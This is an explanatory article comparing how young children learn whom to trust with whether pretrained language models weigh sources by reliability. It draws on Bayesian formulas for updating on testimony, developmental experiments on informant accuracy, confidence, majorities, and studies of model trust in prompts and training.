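# Do pretrained language models learn to trust sources the way children do?

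## What it means to trust a source, for a child and for a language model

People learn much of what they know from other people. Children rely on adults to tell them the names of things, the shape of the Earth and when they were born, and they keep meeting claims they cannot check. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, a study of how children judge speakers, gives as examples the age of the universe and the fact that chlorophyll makes plants green. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends even more on other people, because nearly everything it can state comes from text they wrote. Much of that text is false. Psychologists have long studied how children decide whom to believe. Whether language models come to favour reliable sources in a similar way is a newer question that needs to be worded carefully.

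Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, put a typical version of the child's problem to five-year-olds. Two women on a screen name familiar things. One gets them all right; the other calls an apple a "house" and a bicycle a "shoe". Then two objects appear that the child has never seen. Each woman points to a different one and calls it the "Toma", and the experimenter asks the child which object is the Toma. The objects themselves give no clue, so the child can only go by how accurate each woman was earlier.

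Each woman's statement about the Toma is *testimony*, a claim that someone learns from another person or a text and has not checked. The women are *informants*, as is any other person, outlet or document that makes a claim. Her claims about the apple and the bicycle are part of each woman's *track record*, the observed history of an informant's right and wrong claims. A child who uses that history to decide whom to believe shows *selective trust*, which means believing or consulting some informants more than others because of what one knows about them.

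Trust can be selective without being sensible. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, which compares a teacher and the internet as informants, notes that people respond to an informant's looks and group membership as well as to their apparent knowledge. A child who always believes the prettier speaker is selective, but prettiness has no obvious connection with the truth. *Source-sensitive trust* is the narrower ability to believe an informant's claims more or less depending on how reliable the informant is.

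Both definitions describe a listener's behavior and deliberately leave open the process behind it. Schütte and colleagues explain that psychologists disagree about whether children reason that one speaker is competent or simply pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see. The inner workings of language models are even more disputed, and a definition that required a particular kind of reasoning would prejudge the comparison between children and models.

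### How far a claim should move a listener

Probability theory gives a standard for judging any listener. Before hearing a claim that is either true or false, such as "this object is the Toma", the listener gives it a probability p of being true. The informant has a reliability r, the chance of getting a question like this right, which is the same whether the claim is true or false.

The informant might assert the claim because it is true and the informant is right, which has probability rp. Or the claim might be false and the informant wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − p). The listener's new belief should be the share of the total that comes from the cases where the claim is true:

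belief after hearing the claim = rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p))

This is Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) give the same equation in *Formal models of source reliability*, as part of a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that uses the listener's average estimate of the informant's reliability in place of r.

Suppose the listener thinks the claim unlikely, with p = 0.2. If the informant is right nine times in ten, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the bottom is 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the listener's belief rises to about 0.69. If the informant is right only half the time, the fraction is 0.1 / 0.5 and belief stays at 0.2, because the informant's word is no more informative than a coin flip.

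| Informant's reliability | Belief afterwards, if it was 0.2 | If it was 0.5 | If it was 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The middle column is the position of a child who hears just one woman on the subject of the Toma. With two objects and no other clue, p is 0.5, and the child should believe her exactly as far as she is reliable. (Two women who contradict each other call for a longer calculation, as does any group of informants who may have copied from one another.)

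If a listener puts the probability that a source is right below 0.5, the source's claim counts as evidence for its opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars makes the customer prefer the other. Olsson's model allows for this, but a rival model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann does not. It treats an unreliable informant's statements as unconnected with the truth, so at worst they give the listener no information.

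The formula also gives a way to compare listeners. A listener whose confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.69 no matter who is talking has responded to the testimony but ignored its source. *Source discernment* means changing one's answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. An experimenter can measure it in a child or a model without assuming that either does any arithmetic.

The difficult quantity is r, the source's reliability, because the listener isn't told it. She can estimate it from a track record, but often there isn't one, and then she has to use the claim itself as evidence about the person making it. Merdes and colleagues imagine a social media reader who sees a remote acquaintance endorse the idea that vaccines cause autism. The reader thinks this is false, so she has reason to lower her opinion of the acquaintance. If she had thought him fairly reliable, she also has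 reason to think the claim slightly more likely than she did before.

A listener can come to believe a claim more while trusting its source less. Suppose a listener thinks an informant is equally likely to be right nine times in ten or to be guessing, and so right half the time. The informant's average reliability is then 0.7. If the informant asserts something the listener had given a probability of 0.2, the listener's belief in the claim rises to 0.37. But a guesser makes improbable statements more often than a good informant does, so the probability that this informant is good falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and the average reliability falls to about 0.64. A listener who starts with false beliefs will therefore lose trust in people who could correct them.

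Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a listener is justified in believing a stranger with no track record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts hearing that your team won last night from a friend known to report sports reliably with hearing it from a stranger. Believing the friend is clearly justified. For the stranger, reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on other testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, think a listener may believe what people say unless something counts against it.

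Small children are a problem for the reductionist, because a three-year-old has not lived long enough to check much of what its parents say and yet surely learns from them. A model trained only on text seems an even harder case, because it can check testimony only against more testimony.

### Two ways for a model to meet a claim

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's *weights*, usually billions of numbers inside the function. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, sets the weights. A computer runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Whether this procedure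 rewards truth or only resemblance to the text is a separate question.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of text. Like pretraining, it changes the model's weights. A *prompt* is the text that someone gives the model when using it, such as a question, perhaps with instructions or several documents to consult, and it leaves the weights unchanged. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) distinguishes the two by where the information is stored. A model with frozen weights computes its representation of the prompt afresh each time, whereas fine-tuning writes the information into the weights. Information from a prompt is therefore available only while the prompt is present, but information stored through training remains.

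So a model can encounter the same claim in two different ways. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a test of media literacy for language models, includes a case that resembles the two women and the Toma. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented a government agency and wrote two passages about it. One is written like an encyclopedia entry, has a Britannica web address and puts the agency's annual budget at $11 billion. The other is a short story with the address of a fan fiction site, in which a character recalls a budget of $9.5 billion. If we put both passages in a model's prompt and ask for the budget, the answer shows something about the model's *trust in context*, meaning how it weighs sources in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

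Now suppose the story had been in the model's training data, and somebody asks about the budget months later with no documents in the prompt. Whether the model answers $9.5 billion depends on *trust in training*, meaning how far a document's source affects what the model absorbs into its weights from that document. A model is usually said to have *internalized* a claim if it treats the claim as true when answering later questions. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model that had internalized this claim would not just be able to repeat it, but would suggest travelling to Rome when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower.

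A model may have one form of trust without the other. When both passages are in the prompt, the model can use their web addresses as it answers. In training, the weights are adjusted to make every part of the document more probable, including the false figure. The source would make a difference only if the model stored the figure as something that occurs in a story, or if training left a weaker trace of the figure because of where it came from. A model may be able to tell an encyclopedia from fan fiction without either of these happening.

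*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes models that readily identify certain documents as false when asked about them, yet take on many of the same documents' claims when trained on them. A model could also show the opposite pattern, absorbing little from bad sources in training but copying one that a user pastes into the prompt.

Prompting and training differ in more than reliability. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information by each route. They point out that a model fine-tuned on a statement of the form "B's mother is A" can fail to answer who A's son is, though it answers easily when the statement is in the prompt. A result about prompts is therefore weak evidence about training, on trust or any other subject.

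The two are partly connected, though. A prompt may contain Britannica's web address but rarely its track record. If the address influences a model at all, that is because the model learned something during training about what Britannica is.

The distinction hardly arises for a child, who hears a speaker and learns from her in the same episode. The closest parallel comes from a companion task that Schütte and colleagues gave the same children. They asked which of two objects was the "Mido", another invented word, then asked again with both women out of sight and only pictures of the objects on a sheet of paper. The repeat question tests whether the child has kept the name once its source is gone. The equivalent for a model is a question with no documents attached.

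### Why "pretrained" matters

Practically every language model in use is pretrained, but few are only pretrained. Developers usually go on to fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good replies, and often on people's ratings of its answers. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and tends to please its users. A model trained this way is called *instruction-tuned*, and one that has only been pretrained is called a *base* model.

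Most tests of how models treat sources, including Ahdritz and Kleiman's, use instruction-tuned models, so the models' behaviour cannot simply be attributed to pretraining. A model that succeeds might have learned to be wary of anonymous web pages during the later tuning. Tuning might equally have taught a model to go along with whatever a user supplies, so a failure could hide discernment that the base model had.

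In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo and Churina (2026) examined three instruction-tuned models and found that their internal activity differs between texts that people find trustworthy and texts that they don't. They concluded that the models pick up such cues during pretraining. That may well be right, but an instruction-tuned model carries the effects of both pretraining and instruction tuning, and separating them would require the same measurement on the base model. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) more cautiously attributes trust-like behaviour to both pretraining on human conversation and the tuning that follows.

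The same complication affects work on trust in training, because researchers have to choose a model to start from. Slocum and colleagues mostly trained their false documents into an instruction-tuned version of Llama, one of Meta's language models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia, a model that had only been through pretraining. Both used fine-tuning as a substitute for pretraining a model from scratch, because it takes far less computation. It is uncertain how good a substitute this is, since a few thousand documents on one subject, added after all the other training, may not affect a model as they would if they were scattered throughout pretraining.

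This matters for *truthful training*, which aims to make a model's statements true rather than popular, agreeable or typical of its data. A rumour on a thousand web pages is typical of the data whether or not it is true, and a flattering answer can earn a high rating and be wrong. If pretraining already gives a model some source-sensitive trust, truthful training can build on it. Otherwise, developers will have to instil it by choosing which documents to train on, labelling where each one came from, or correcting the model's answers afterwards.

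## How children judge a single informant's accuracy, knowledge and motives

Developmental psychologists have been running experiments like the one with the two women and the Toma for more than twenty years, and have found that accuracy is only one of the things that affect whom children trust. Even three-year-olds can use a speaker's track record if it is simple enough, and older children can use more complicated ones. But preschoolers also favour people who are familiar or nice, and a young child who hears only one speaker will usually believe her.

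### The standard experiment

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) used a typical version of the experiment in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. A child watches short films in which a man puts an object on a table between two women in different-coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is. In the history phase, the objects are familiar. When the object is a brush, one woman calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. The experimenter repeats both answers and asks the child for the right name, to confirm that the child knows it.

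After four familiar objects, the child sees four that a preschooler is very unlikely to know, including a toilet flapper and part of a lawn sprinkler. Before each film, the experimenter shows a picture of the object and asks which woman the child would like to ask about it (the *ask* question). In the film, one woman calls the object a "fep" and the other calls it a "riff". The experimenter then asks the child which it is (the *endorse* question). Twice in the session, the experimenter also asks directly which woman was not very good at answering.

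A child may do well on one kind of question and badly on another. For example, she might know who made the mistakes but still choose "riff" because she likes how it sounds. Children always choose between two women, so a child who ignores their track records will pick the more accurate one about half the time, and the baseline is 50%.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, ran an early experiment with three- and four-year-olds. Children who could consistently say which speaker had been reliable or unreliable went on to trust the reliable one about new names. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one speaker named three familiar objects correctly and the other got all three wrong. Four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, asked the accurate speaker for information,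 believed her, and predicted that she would be right in future.

In the second experiment, the poor informant said she did not know the names of familiar things instead of getting them wrong, and this time both age groups preferred the knowledgeable speaker. In the third, children were also selective about whom they trusted for nonverbal information about objects.

Three-year-olds could cope with an ignorant speaker but not a mistaken one. Koenig and Harris suggested that this is because a wrong name makes sense only to a child who understands that people can have false beliefs, and most three-year-olds do not understand this. A simpler possibility is that the three-year-olds lost track of which woman was which.

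Pasquini and colleagues tested both ideas. They made the women easier to tell apart by keeping each woman in the same place, having the experimenter repeat what each had said, and adding a fourth familiar object. With this help, three-year-olds endorsed the accurate woman's name for the new object 67% of the time. Corriveau and Harris (2009) also describe these three changes in *Choosing your informant*.

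To test whether selective trust depends on understanding false belief, Pasquini and colleagues showed each child a crayon box that turned out to contain candles, and asked what somebody who had not looked inside would expect to find. Eighteen children got every such question wrong. Yet when one woman had always been right and the other always wrong, these children averaged 7 out of 10 on the questions about whom to trust, where guessing would have given them 5. So a child can apparently trust selectively without understanding false belief. The researchers are cautious about this because their candle task was hard even for four-year-olds and another research group had found a link between the two abilities.

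### How many mistakes, and how bad

Few people outside a laboratory are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of the four familiar objects each woman named correctly. They tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 others in a second, and excluded a few who had agreed with an obviously wrong name. The table shows the share of trials on which children chose the more accurate woman.

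| Correct names out of four | Age 3: ask | Age 3: endorse | Age 4: ask | Age 4: endorse | Calculated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 against 1 | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 against 0 (first experiment) | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% | 91% |
| 3 against 0 (second experiment) | 58% | 55% | 72% | 69% | 91% |
| 3 against 1 | 49% | 51% | 53% | 62% | 80% |

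The last column is a yardstick from probability theory. A listener who starts with no idea how reliable a stranger is can estimate her reliability as (correct answers + 1) / (questions + 2), which comes to 2/3 for a woman with three right out of four and 1/3 for a woman with one. Suppose that exactly one of the two is right about the new object. If their reliabilities are r₁ and r₂, the probability that it is the first woman is

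r₁(1 − r₂) / (r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁))

For the bottom row this gives (4/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.8. A listener's choices need not match this belief, since one who only wanted to be right as often as possible would follow the more accurate woman every time in every row. Still, the four-year-olds' endorsements fall off roughly as the calculated belief does, while the three-year-olds' drop to chance as soon as the more accurate woman has made a single mistake.

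Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust each person until that person makes an error, and then stop trusting them. If both women have erred, such a child has no reason to prefer either. The result in the bottom row does not fit this account. Three-year-olds there chose at random whom to ask and whose answer to endorse, but when asked which woman had been better, they answered correctly 68% of the time, so they had evidently noticed a difference that they did not use.

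Four-year-olds seem to keep some kind of count of an informant's answers, but these four films cannot show whether they count errors or track the proportion of right answers. Pasquini and colleagues proposed a test with three informants, where A is right four times out of four, B four times out of eight, and C zero times out of four. A child who tracks proportions should prefer A to B and B to C, while a child who only counts errors should rate B and C equally, because each made four. The difference matters outside the laboratory because even reliable people accumulate errors if they talk a lot.

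The evidence that children count how often an informant is right is also weak in the most important case. When one woman had given three right answers and the other had given one, four-year-olds endorsed the more accurate woman's names on 62% of trials and chose at random which woman to ask.

Later work suggests that children need several more years to make finer comparisons. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* (Baer, Malik and Odic, 2021) pooled four experiments with 374 children aged four to seven. Children saw three drawings by each of two women who were supposed to copy a shape at exactly the right size. Both women always got the size wrong, one by a factor of 1.2 and the other by a factor of 2 or sometimes 3. The children said who had won the contest, whom they would ask for help in another one, and which of two further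 copies was probably closer to a shape they could not see.

| Age | Chose the better copyist as winner | Asked her for help | Endorsed her copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49% | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 | 77% | 68% | 58% |
| 7 | 88% | 80% | 59% |

This does not contradict Pasquini's result, because the two tasks require different judgments. A child can count wrong names by sorting each answer into right or wrong, but that sorting doesn't help in the drawing contest, where the child has to compare the sizes of errors across several drawings and link the result to a person. Four-year-olds did not pick out the winner, so their failure to ask her for help is weak evidence about trust. Eyesight was probably not the problem, since in one of the experiments four-year-olds judged which of two shapes was larger with 76% accuracy.

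Endorsement figures stay low even at age seven, but the endorsement question was odd. In most versions the two final copies were the same size, so children had to choose between identical shapes by the copyists' reputations alone. When Baer and colleagues reworded the question in the last experiment to make clear that a guess was fine, six- and seven-year-olds endorsed the better copyist about two-thirds of the time.

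Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that people's accuracy fluctuates, so a good listener has to keep revising how far to trust someone. Young children at least remember what they have learned about a speaker. Pasquini and colleagues mention a study in which three- and four-year-olds still preferred the accurate informant a week after the history phase, though they had met neither informant in between.

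The results of a single experiment with twenty children per age group can depend heavily on chance, so pooled results are important here. In *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) carried out three meta-analyses (statistical combinations of earlier results) covering 51 studies and 88 experiments with children aged three to six. In the first, children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to endorse that informant's claims. In the second, children showed a similar-sized preference for informants with attractive social qualities.

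A separate review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), reports effect sizes for past accuracy. The measure, d, is roughly the distance between children's average score and chance, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Median effect of past accuracy | Ask | Endorse |
|---|---|---|
| Age 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Age 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
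| When a social quality interferes | −0.03 | −0.17 |

On the same scale, Pasquini's three-year-olds showed an effect of about 0.6 for endorsing a woman who was always accurate over one who was always inaccurate. The four-year-olds showed an effect of about 2.0 in that comparison, but only 0.4 when one informant was right three times and the other once. A typical effect size for four-year-olds therefore describes how they treat sharply contrasting informants, and overstates how strongly they would favor the more accurate of two ordinary ones.

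Children may become selective about whom they learn from before age three. In *How Children Learn from Others*, Sobel and Finiasz (2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants, and found that even the youngest groups were selective.

### Knowledge, expertise and confidence

An informant can give correct answers every time without knowing them herself. Einav and Robinson (2011) compared an informant who answered questions unaided with one who asked for help and repeated the correct answer she received. Both gave correct answers, but children preferred to learn from the one who had needed no help, so they were not judging by accuracy alone.

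Children also consider whether a person is in a position to know. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds had to find out what was in a box. The children believed someone who had looked inside over someone who had not, even if the person who had looked had been less accurate in the past.

Young children take an informant's knowledge into account in some situations but not others. In *Gaining knowledge via other minds*, when a suggestion about a box's contents was already available, three- and four-year-olds trusted it more if it came from someone who had seen inside. When children had to ask for a suggestion themselves, even four- and five-year-olds were no more likely to ask the person who had looked inside than someone who had not.

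Children also have to judge what each informant knows about, because a good informant on one subject may be useless on another. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) reviews experiments in which preschoolers did this well. After meeting one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them, children asked the first for names and took broken toys to the second. They also asked adults about food and other children about toys.

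Koenig and Jaswal (2011) found that distrust spreads further than trust. Preschoolers preferred a dog expert for questions about dogs, but gave her no special credit on other subjects. A speaker who had been bad at naming dogs lost their trust on other subjects as well. This may be reasonable, since misnaming a familiar animal shows a more general unreliability than an ordinary gap in knowledge does. But it also means that a child could ignore a person who is right about most things.

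Anyone can sound confident, whether or not they are right. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues tested how 96 four- and five-year-olds weigh confidence against past accuracy. Half the children went straight to a test in which two women gave different facts about unfamiliar animals. One was confident ("Oh, I know!") and the other shrugged and said "I guess". These children sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials. The other half first heard the women talk about familiar animals. The hesitant woman was always right (whales live in the water) and the confident one was always wrong (whales live in the ground). In the test that followed, these children sided with the confident woman on 40% of trials.

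The second figure combines two age groups that behaved differently. Children under about five years and two months followed the confident but inaccurate woman 49% of the time, as if accuracy and confidence cancelled out. Older children followed her 32% of the time. Most children in both groups could say afterwards which woman had been right, so the younger ones had not simply forgotten.

Brosseau-Liard and colleagues give two possible reasons. Younger children may not realize that a record of being right is better evidence than a confident manner, or they may realize it but be unable to resist confidence when they see it. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that children leaned towards one set of invented answers whoever gave it, and that this had a stronger effect than either the women's past accuracy or the child's age.

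Adults are better than children at judging confidence, though not always. In another experiment that Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe, two witnesses each got one fact right and one wrong. The first was confident both times, while the second was unsure about the fact she got wrong. Adults later believed the second witness, who seemed to know the limits of her knowledge. Five- and six-year-olds believed the first, as did adults who had to do another task at the same time.

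### Niceness, honesty and strangers

A knowledgeable informant may still want to mislead. In *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony*, 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults chose between informants with opposite traits, such as an honest person and a dishonest one. Both groups used these traits to decide whom to ask and believe. For children, the traits also affected judgments about who knew what, even though a person's character does not determine what she has seen.

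This confusion takes several forms. Hermes and colleagues report that children expect nice people to be clever and clever people to be nice. Three- to five-year-olds also prefer to learn new words from a strong person over a weak one and from an attractive person over an unattractive one.

Age makes a large difference when such qualities compete with accuracy. In their third meta-analysis, Tong and colleagues found that three-year-olds had no consistent preference for a knowledgeable informant with an unappealing social quality over a less knowledgeable one with an appealing quality. Children aged four to six consistently preferred the more knowledgeable informant. The near-zero medians in the 2019 review give a less favorable picture, but may come from combining children from before and after this change.

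An informant's track record can reverse children's initial preferences. Corriveau and colleagues, in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology*, cite an experiment by Jaswal and Neely (2006) in which three- and four-year-olds at first trusted an adult more than a child, then switched to the child after the adult proved inaccurate and the child did not.

Most of these experiments provide only indirect evidence about how children judge honesty. A woman who calls a brush a plate might be mistaken, joking or lying, and Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which the children assumed. They doubt the children thought she was joking, because the distrust lasted a week. They also think it unlikely that the children thought she was lying, because children's understanding of lies changes considerably between ages three and four, while the pattern of trust over that week was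 similar at both ages.

Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested whether children would trust a stranger when doing so could be dangerous. In a Chinese kindergarten, an adult playing with a child left to take a phone call. A stranger came in, played for a while, and said she knew the child's parents. She gave either their real names or wrong ones, then invited the child to a car outside for a present. This experiment had 60 children, and a second one with a male stranger also had 60, so each figure below is based on about 15 children.

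| Children who agreed to leave | Woman, right names | Woman, wrong names | Man, right names | Man, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 3–4 | 69% | 57% | 47% | 73% |
| Age 5–6 | 47% | 7% | 27% | 7% |

Younger children ignored whether the stranger got the names right, and more of them left with the man when he got the names wrong. Among older children, accuracy had a clear effect for the woman, but the difference for the man was four children against one, which could easily be chance. Knowing about abduction seemed to help a good deal, since nearly all the children who refused had learned both at home and at kindergarten not to go with strangers. But Mou and colleagues did not assign that teaching at random, and older children may have had more of it.

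The older children did better by the standards of the naming experiments, because they noticed false information and became warier of the person who gave it. Yet almost half of them were willing to leave with a woman because she knew their parents' names, which an abductor could easily find out. Her accuracy was evidence of her knowledge but hardly any evidence of her intentions. A listener who treats reliability as one general quality can be misled by an informant who is deliberately accurate about things that are easy to check.

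### Believing a lone speaker

In the standard experiment two informants disagree, so the child cannot believe them both. It measures whether she trusts one more than the other, and reveals very little about how much she trusts either. A child who was sceptical of both women and a child who was inclined to believe anything could produce the same score. (A test that shows a language model two contradictory documents has the same limitation.)

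Young children seem far more gullible with a single informant. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, Jaswal, Carrington Croft and colleagues (2010) hid a sticker and had an experimenter tell three-year-olds that it was somewhere else. The children looked in the wrong place, as anyone would the first time, but Hermes and colleagues note that they were still following the false advice after eight trials.

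Other three-year-olds saw the experimenter silently mark the wrong place with an arrow, and they soon learned to look in the other place. Three-year-olds could evidently detect a misleading signal and act on it, so their difficulty was specific to being told something by a person.

Hermes and colleagues list similar findings with children between two and four, who kept following an unreliable informant even when her hints contradicted their own experience, when they stood to gain by ignoring her, or when the experimenter had introduced her as a "big liar". Older children, and those with better self-control and working memory, were more likely to resist. One interpretation is that young children believe claims automatically and need an effort to stop. Another is that they care more about getting on with the adult than about finding the sticker, so they may follow her hints partly out of politeness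 rather than belief.

*Living in a digital ecology* reports that three- and four-year-olds trusted or distrusted voice assistants and robots based on the machines' past accuracy, but generally trusted a human even after she had made mistakes. The children's beliefs about each informant's agency helped explain how much they trusted voice assistants and humans.

Believing people by default can be reasonable. Under the formula for updating on testimony, a listener should move a long way towards the claims of a generally reliable informant, and small children hear mostly from parents and teachers, who rarely mislead them on purpose. The children's weakness in the sticker game is that they barely revise this default after repeated evidence against one speaker.

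Children can accept a claim at first and still check it later. In *The quest for truth*, 144 children aged five to seven heard a surprising claim from one person, who had either a local or a foreign accent, and then had a chance to test it. Nearly all of them accepted the claim at first, whatever the accent, so their initial answers alone would have shown no sign of selective trust. But the accent affected how they tested the claim and whether they still believed it afterwards.

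How carefully children check a claim also depends on the claims they have seen before. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) showed children statements about familiar animals, some of them plainly false, and then gave them a new claim that they could investigate. Children who had seen more falsehoods gathered more evidence before making up their minds. They could infer from the earlier errors that claims in this setting needed checking, but not whether the new claim was true. By that reasoning, a child who sees only true statements gets little practice in spotting false ones.

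### What the choices depend on

Psychologists broadly agree on these patterns of behaviour but disagree about what produces them. One view is that children reason about what an informant knows. If a woman calls brushes plates, they infer that she does not know many words and so probably does not know the new one. Children's preference for informants who answer unaided supports this view, as does the way they match experts to subjects. Another view is that children form a general impression of somebody as good or bad and apply it to everything, which would explain why they think strong or attractive people know more words.

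Hermes and colleagues propose that both are right. They suggest that children have a fast, automatic process that follows two rules of thumb: believe people, and if two people disagree, believe the better one, whatever she is better at. A slower process reasons about what each person actually knows. It takes over when the rules of thumb give no answer, if the child has the background knowledge and mental resources to use it.

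One experiment gave the same children two similar problems. In the first, the children met a strong person and a weak one, or an accurate speaker and an inaccurate one. They chose the strong or accurate person for every task, even choosing the strong person to name new objects. In the second, one person was strong and the other was knowledgeable, so neither was better overall. The children chose the strong person to lift a dumbbell and the knowledgeable one to name objects. Children with better self-control and working memory did better on the second problem, but not the first.

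What looks like a switch from a crude process to a rational one could be a single process with more information in the second problem. In the first problem, the children knew nothing about either person's vocabulary. They had nothing to lose by choosing the strong person, and that was the better guess if people who are good at one thing are even slightly more likely to be good at another. The link with mental resources is harder to explain with a single process. The two-process account also predicts that adults will fall back on the crude rules when distracted, and adults who were busy with something else did believe the overconfident witness.

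Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, are more sceptical about young children's reasoning. They argue that the history phase trains the child to associate one informant with success, so a preference for her might reflect only that association. Their task removed that cue. A child had to open a locked box and could watch one of four people try to open a box of their own, but only one of the four could provide the information the child needed. The right choice depended on which box each person had, not on their age or gender. Among 218 children from three to eight, performance improved with age and was especially good at seven and eight. This suggests that children can work out who has the information they need only years after they begin to prefer someone who has been right before.

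Baer and colleagues also used their drawing contest to test whether children judge how likely someone else is to be right by imagining doing the task themselves and consulting their own sense of certainty. If so, children who are good judges of their own certainty should also be good judges of other people's accuracy. Among all 374 children, the correlations between the two abilities were between 0.03 and 0.07 after controlling for age. The data favoured no connection over a connection by a factor of about four to six.

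The usual design cannot easily rule out the remaining possibility, that children simply pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, point out that this account and the reasoning accounts both predict that children will learn more from the reliable speaker. In the standard experiment, she already has their attention by the time she names the new object.

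Schütte and colleagues avoided this problem in their Mido task by reversing the order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two women disagree about which object was the Mido, when the children had no reason to attend to one woman more than the other. They learned only afterwards that one of the women called a baby a "car" and a ball a "dog". Then the experimenter asked which object was the Mido. Of the 37 children who picked a single object, 29 picked the one that the accurate woman had pointed to. The result was much the same when the women were out of sight. When the experimenter asked for a reason, 16 of those 29 children mentioned how reliable the women had been.

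An earlier experiment with four-year-olds was ambiguous because about half of them changed their minds after the first speaker proved unreliable, as would be expected if they were guessing. *I Don't Believe What You Said Before* (Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel, 2020) also reports that preschoolers discount a speaker's earlier claims once she proves inaccurate. Attention at the moment of learning cannot explain a preference that children form later. A generally good impression of the speaker could still explain it if that impression also affected how children judged her earlier claims, but the reasons children gave suggest that many of them were thinking about reliability.

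Revising an old belief in this way requires remembering who said what. Schütte and colleagues checked for this, and excluded seven children who could not remember which woman had named which object. Similarly, if a language model learns a claim from a website in training and only later encounters evidence that the site is unreliable, it can correct the claim on that ground only if its weights have kept some connection between the claim and the site.

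## How children weigh majorities, dissenters and shared sources

Several informants who agree are usually better evidence than one, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake separately. But if one is repeating another, a single mistake can make both wrong. Agreement therefore adds evidence only to the extent that the informants reached their views independently.

The calculation for one informant extends to several, and is simplest in odds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the listener has no idea which is right, so the odds start even. An informant of reliability r who says A multiplies the odds on A by r/(1 − r), and one who says B multiplies them by (1 − r)/r. Now let two informants of reliability 0.7 say A and one of reliability 0.8 say B. If all three judged independently, the odds on A are

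(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 49/36

A then has a probability of 49/85, or about 0.58, and the listener should side with the majority. If one of the pair copied the other, only one of their two factors counts:

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) = 7/12

This gives A a probability of 7/19, or about 0.37, and the listener should side with the dissenter.

Listeners rarely know for certain who copied whom. If the second informant copied the first with probability c, the second informant's factor shrinks from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7 + 0.3c)/(0.3 + 0.7c), and the majority loses its advantage once c passes about 0.21. In this example, a one-in-four chance of copying makes the dissenter more likely to be right, but a child who only counts informants will always side with the majority.

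### Siding with the majority

Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, showed 32 children aged three and four films in which four women sat behind three unfamiliar objects. A voice asked the women to point to "the modi". Three of them pointed to one object and the fourth pointed to another. When the experimenter asked the children which was the modi, three-year-olds picked the majority's object 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%. Guessing among all three objects would give 33%. Both groups also preferred the majority's object when measured against a stricter baseline of 50%, the rate expected if children guessed only between the two objects the women had pointed to.

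Two members of the majority then left. The remaining one and the former dissenter gave different names for new objects, as in the standard experiment with two informants. On about 60% of trials, children accepted the name given by the woman from the majority. The preference was modest, but neither woman had been shown to be right about anything, and nobody else was now agreeing with either of them.

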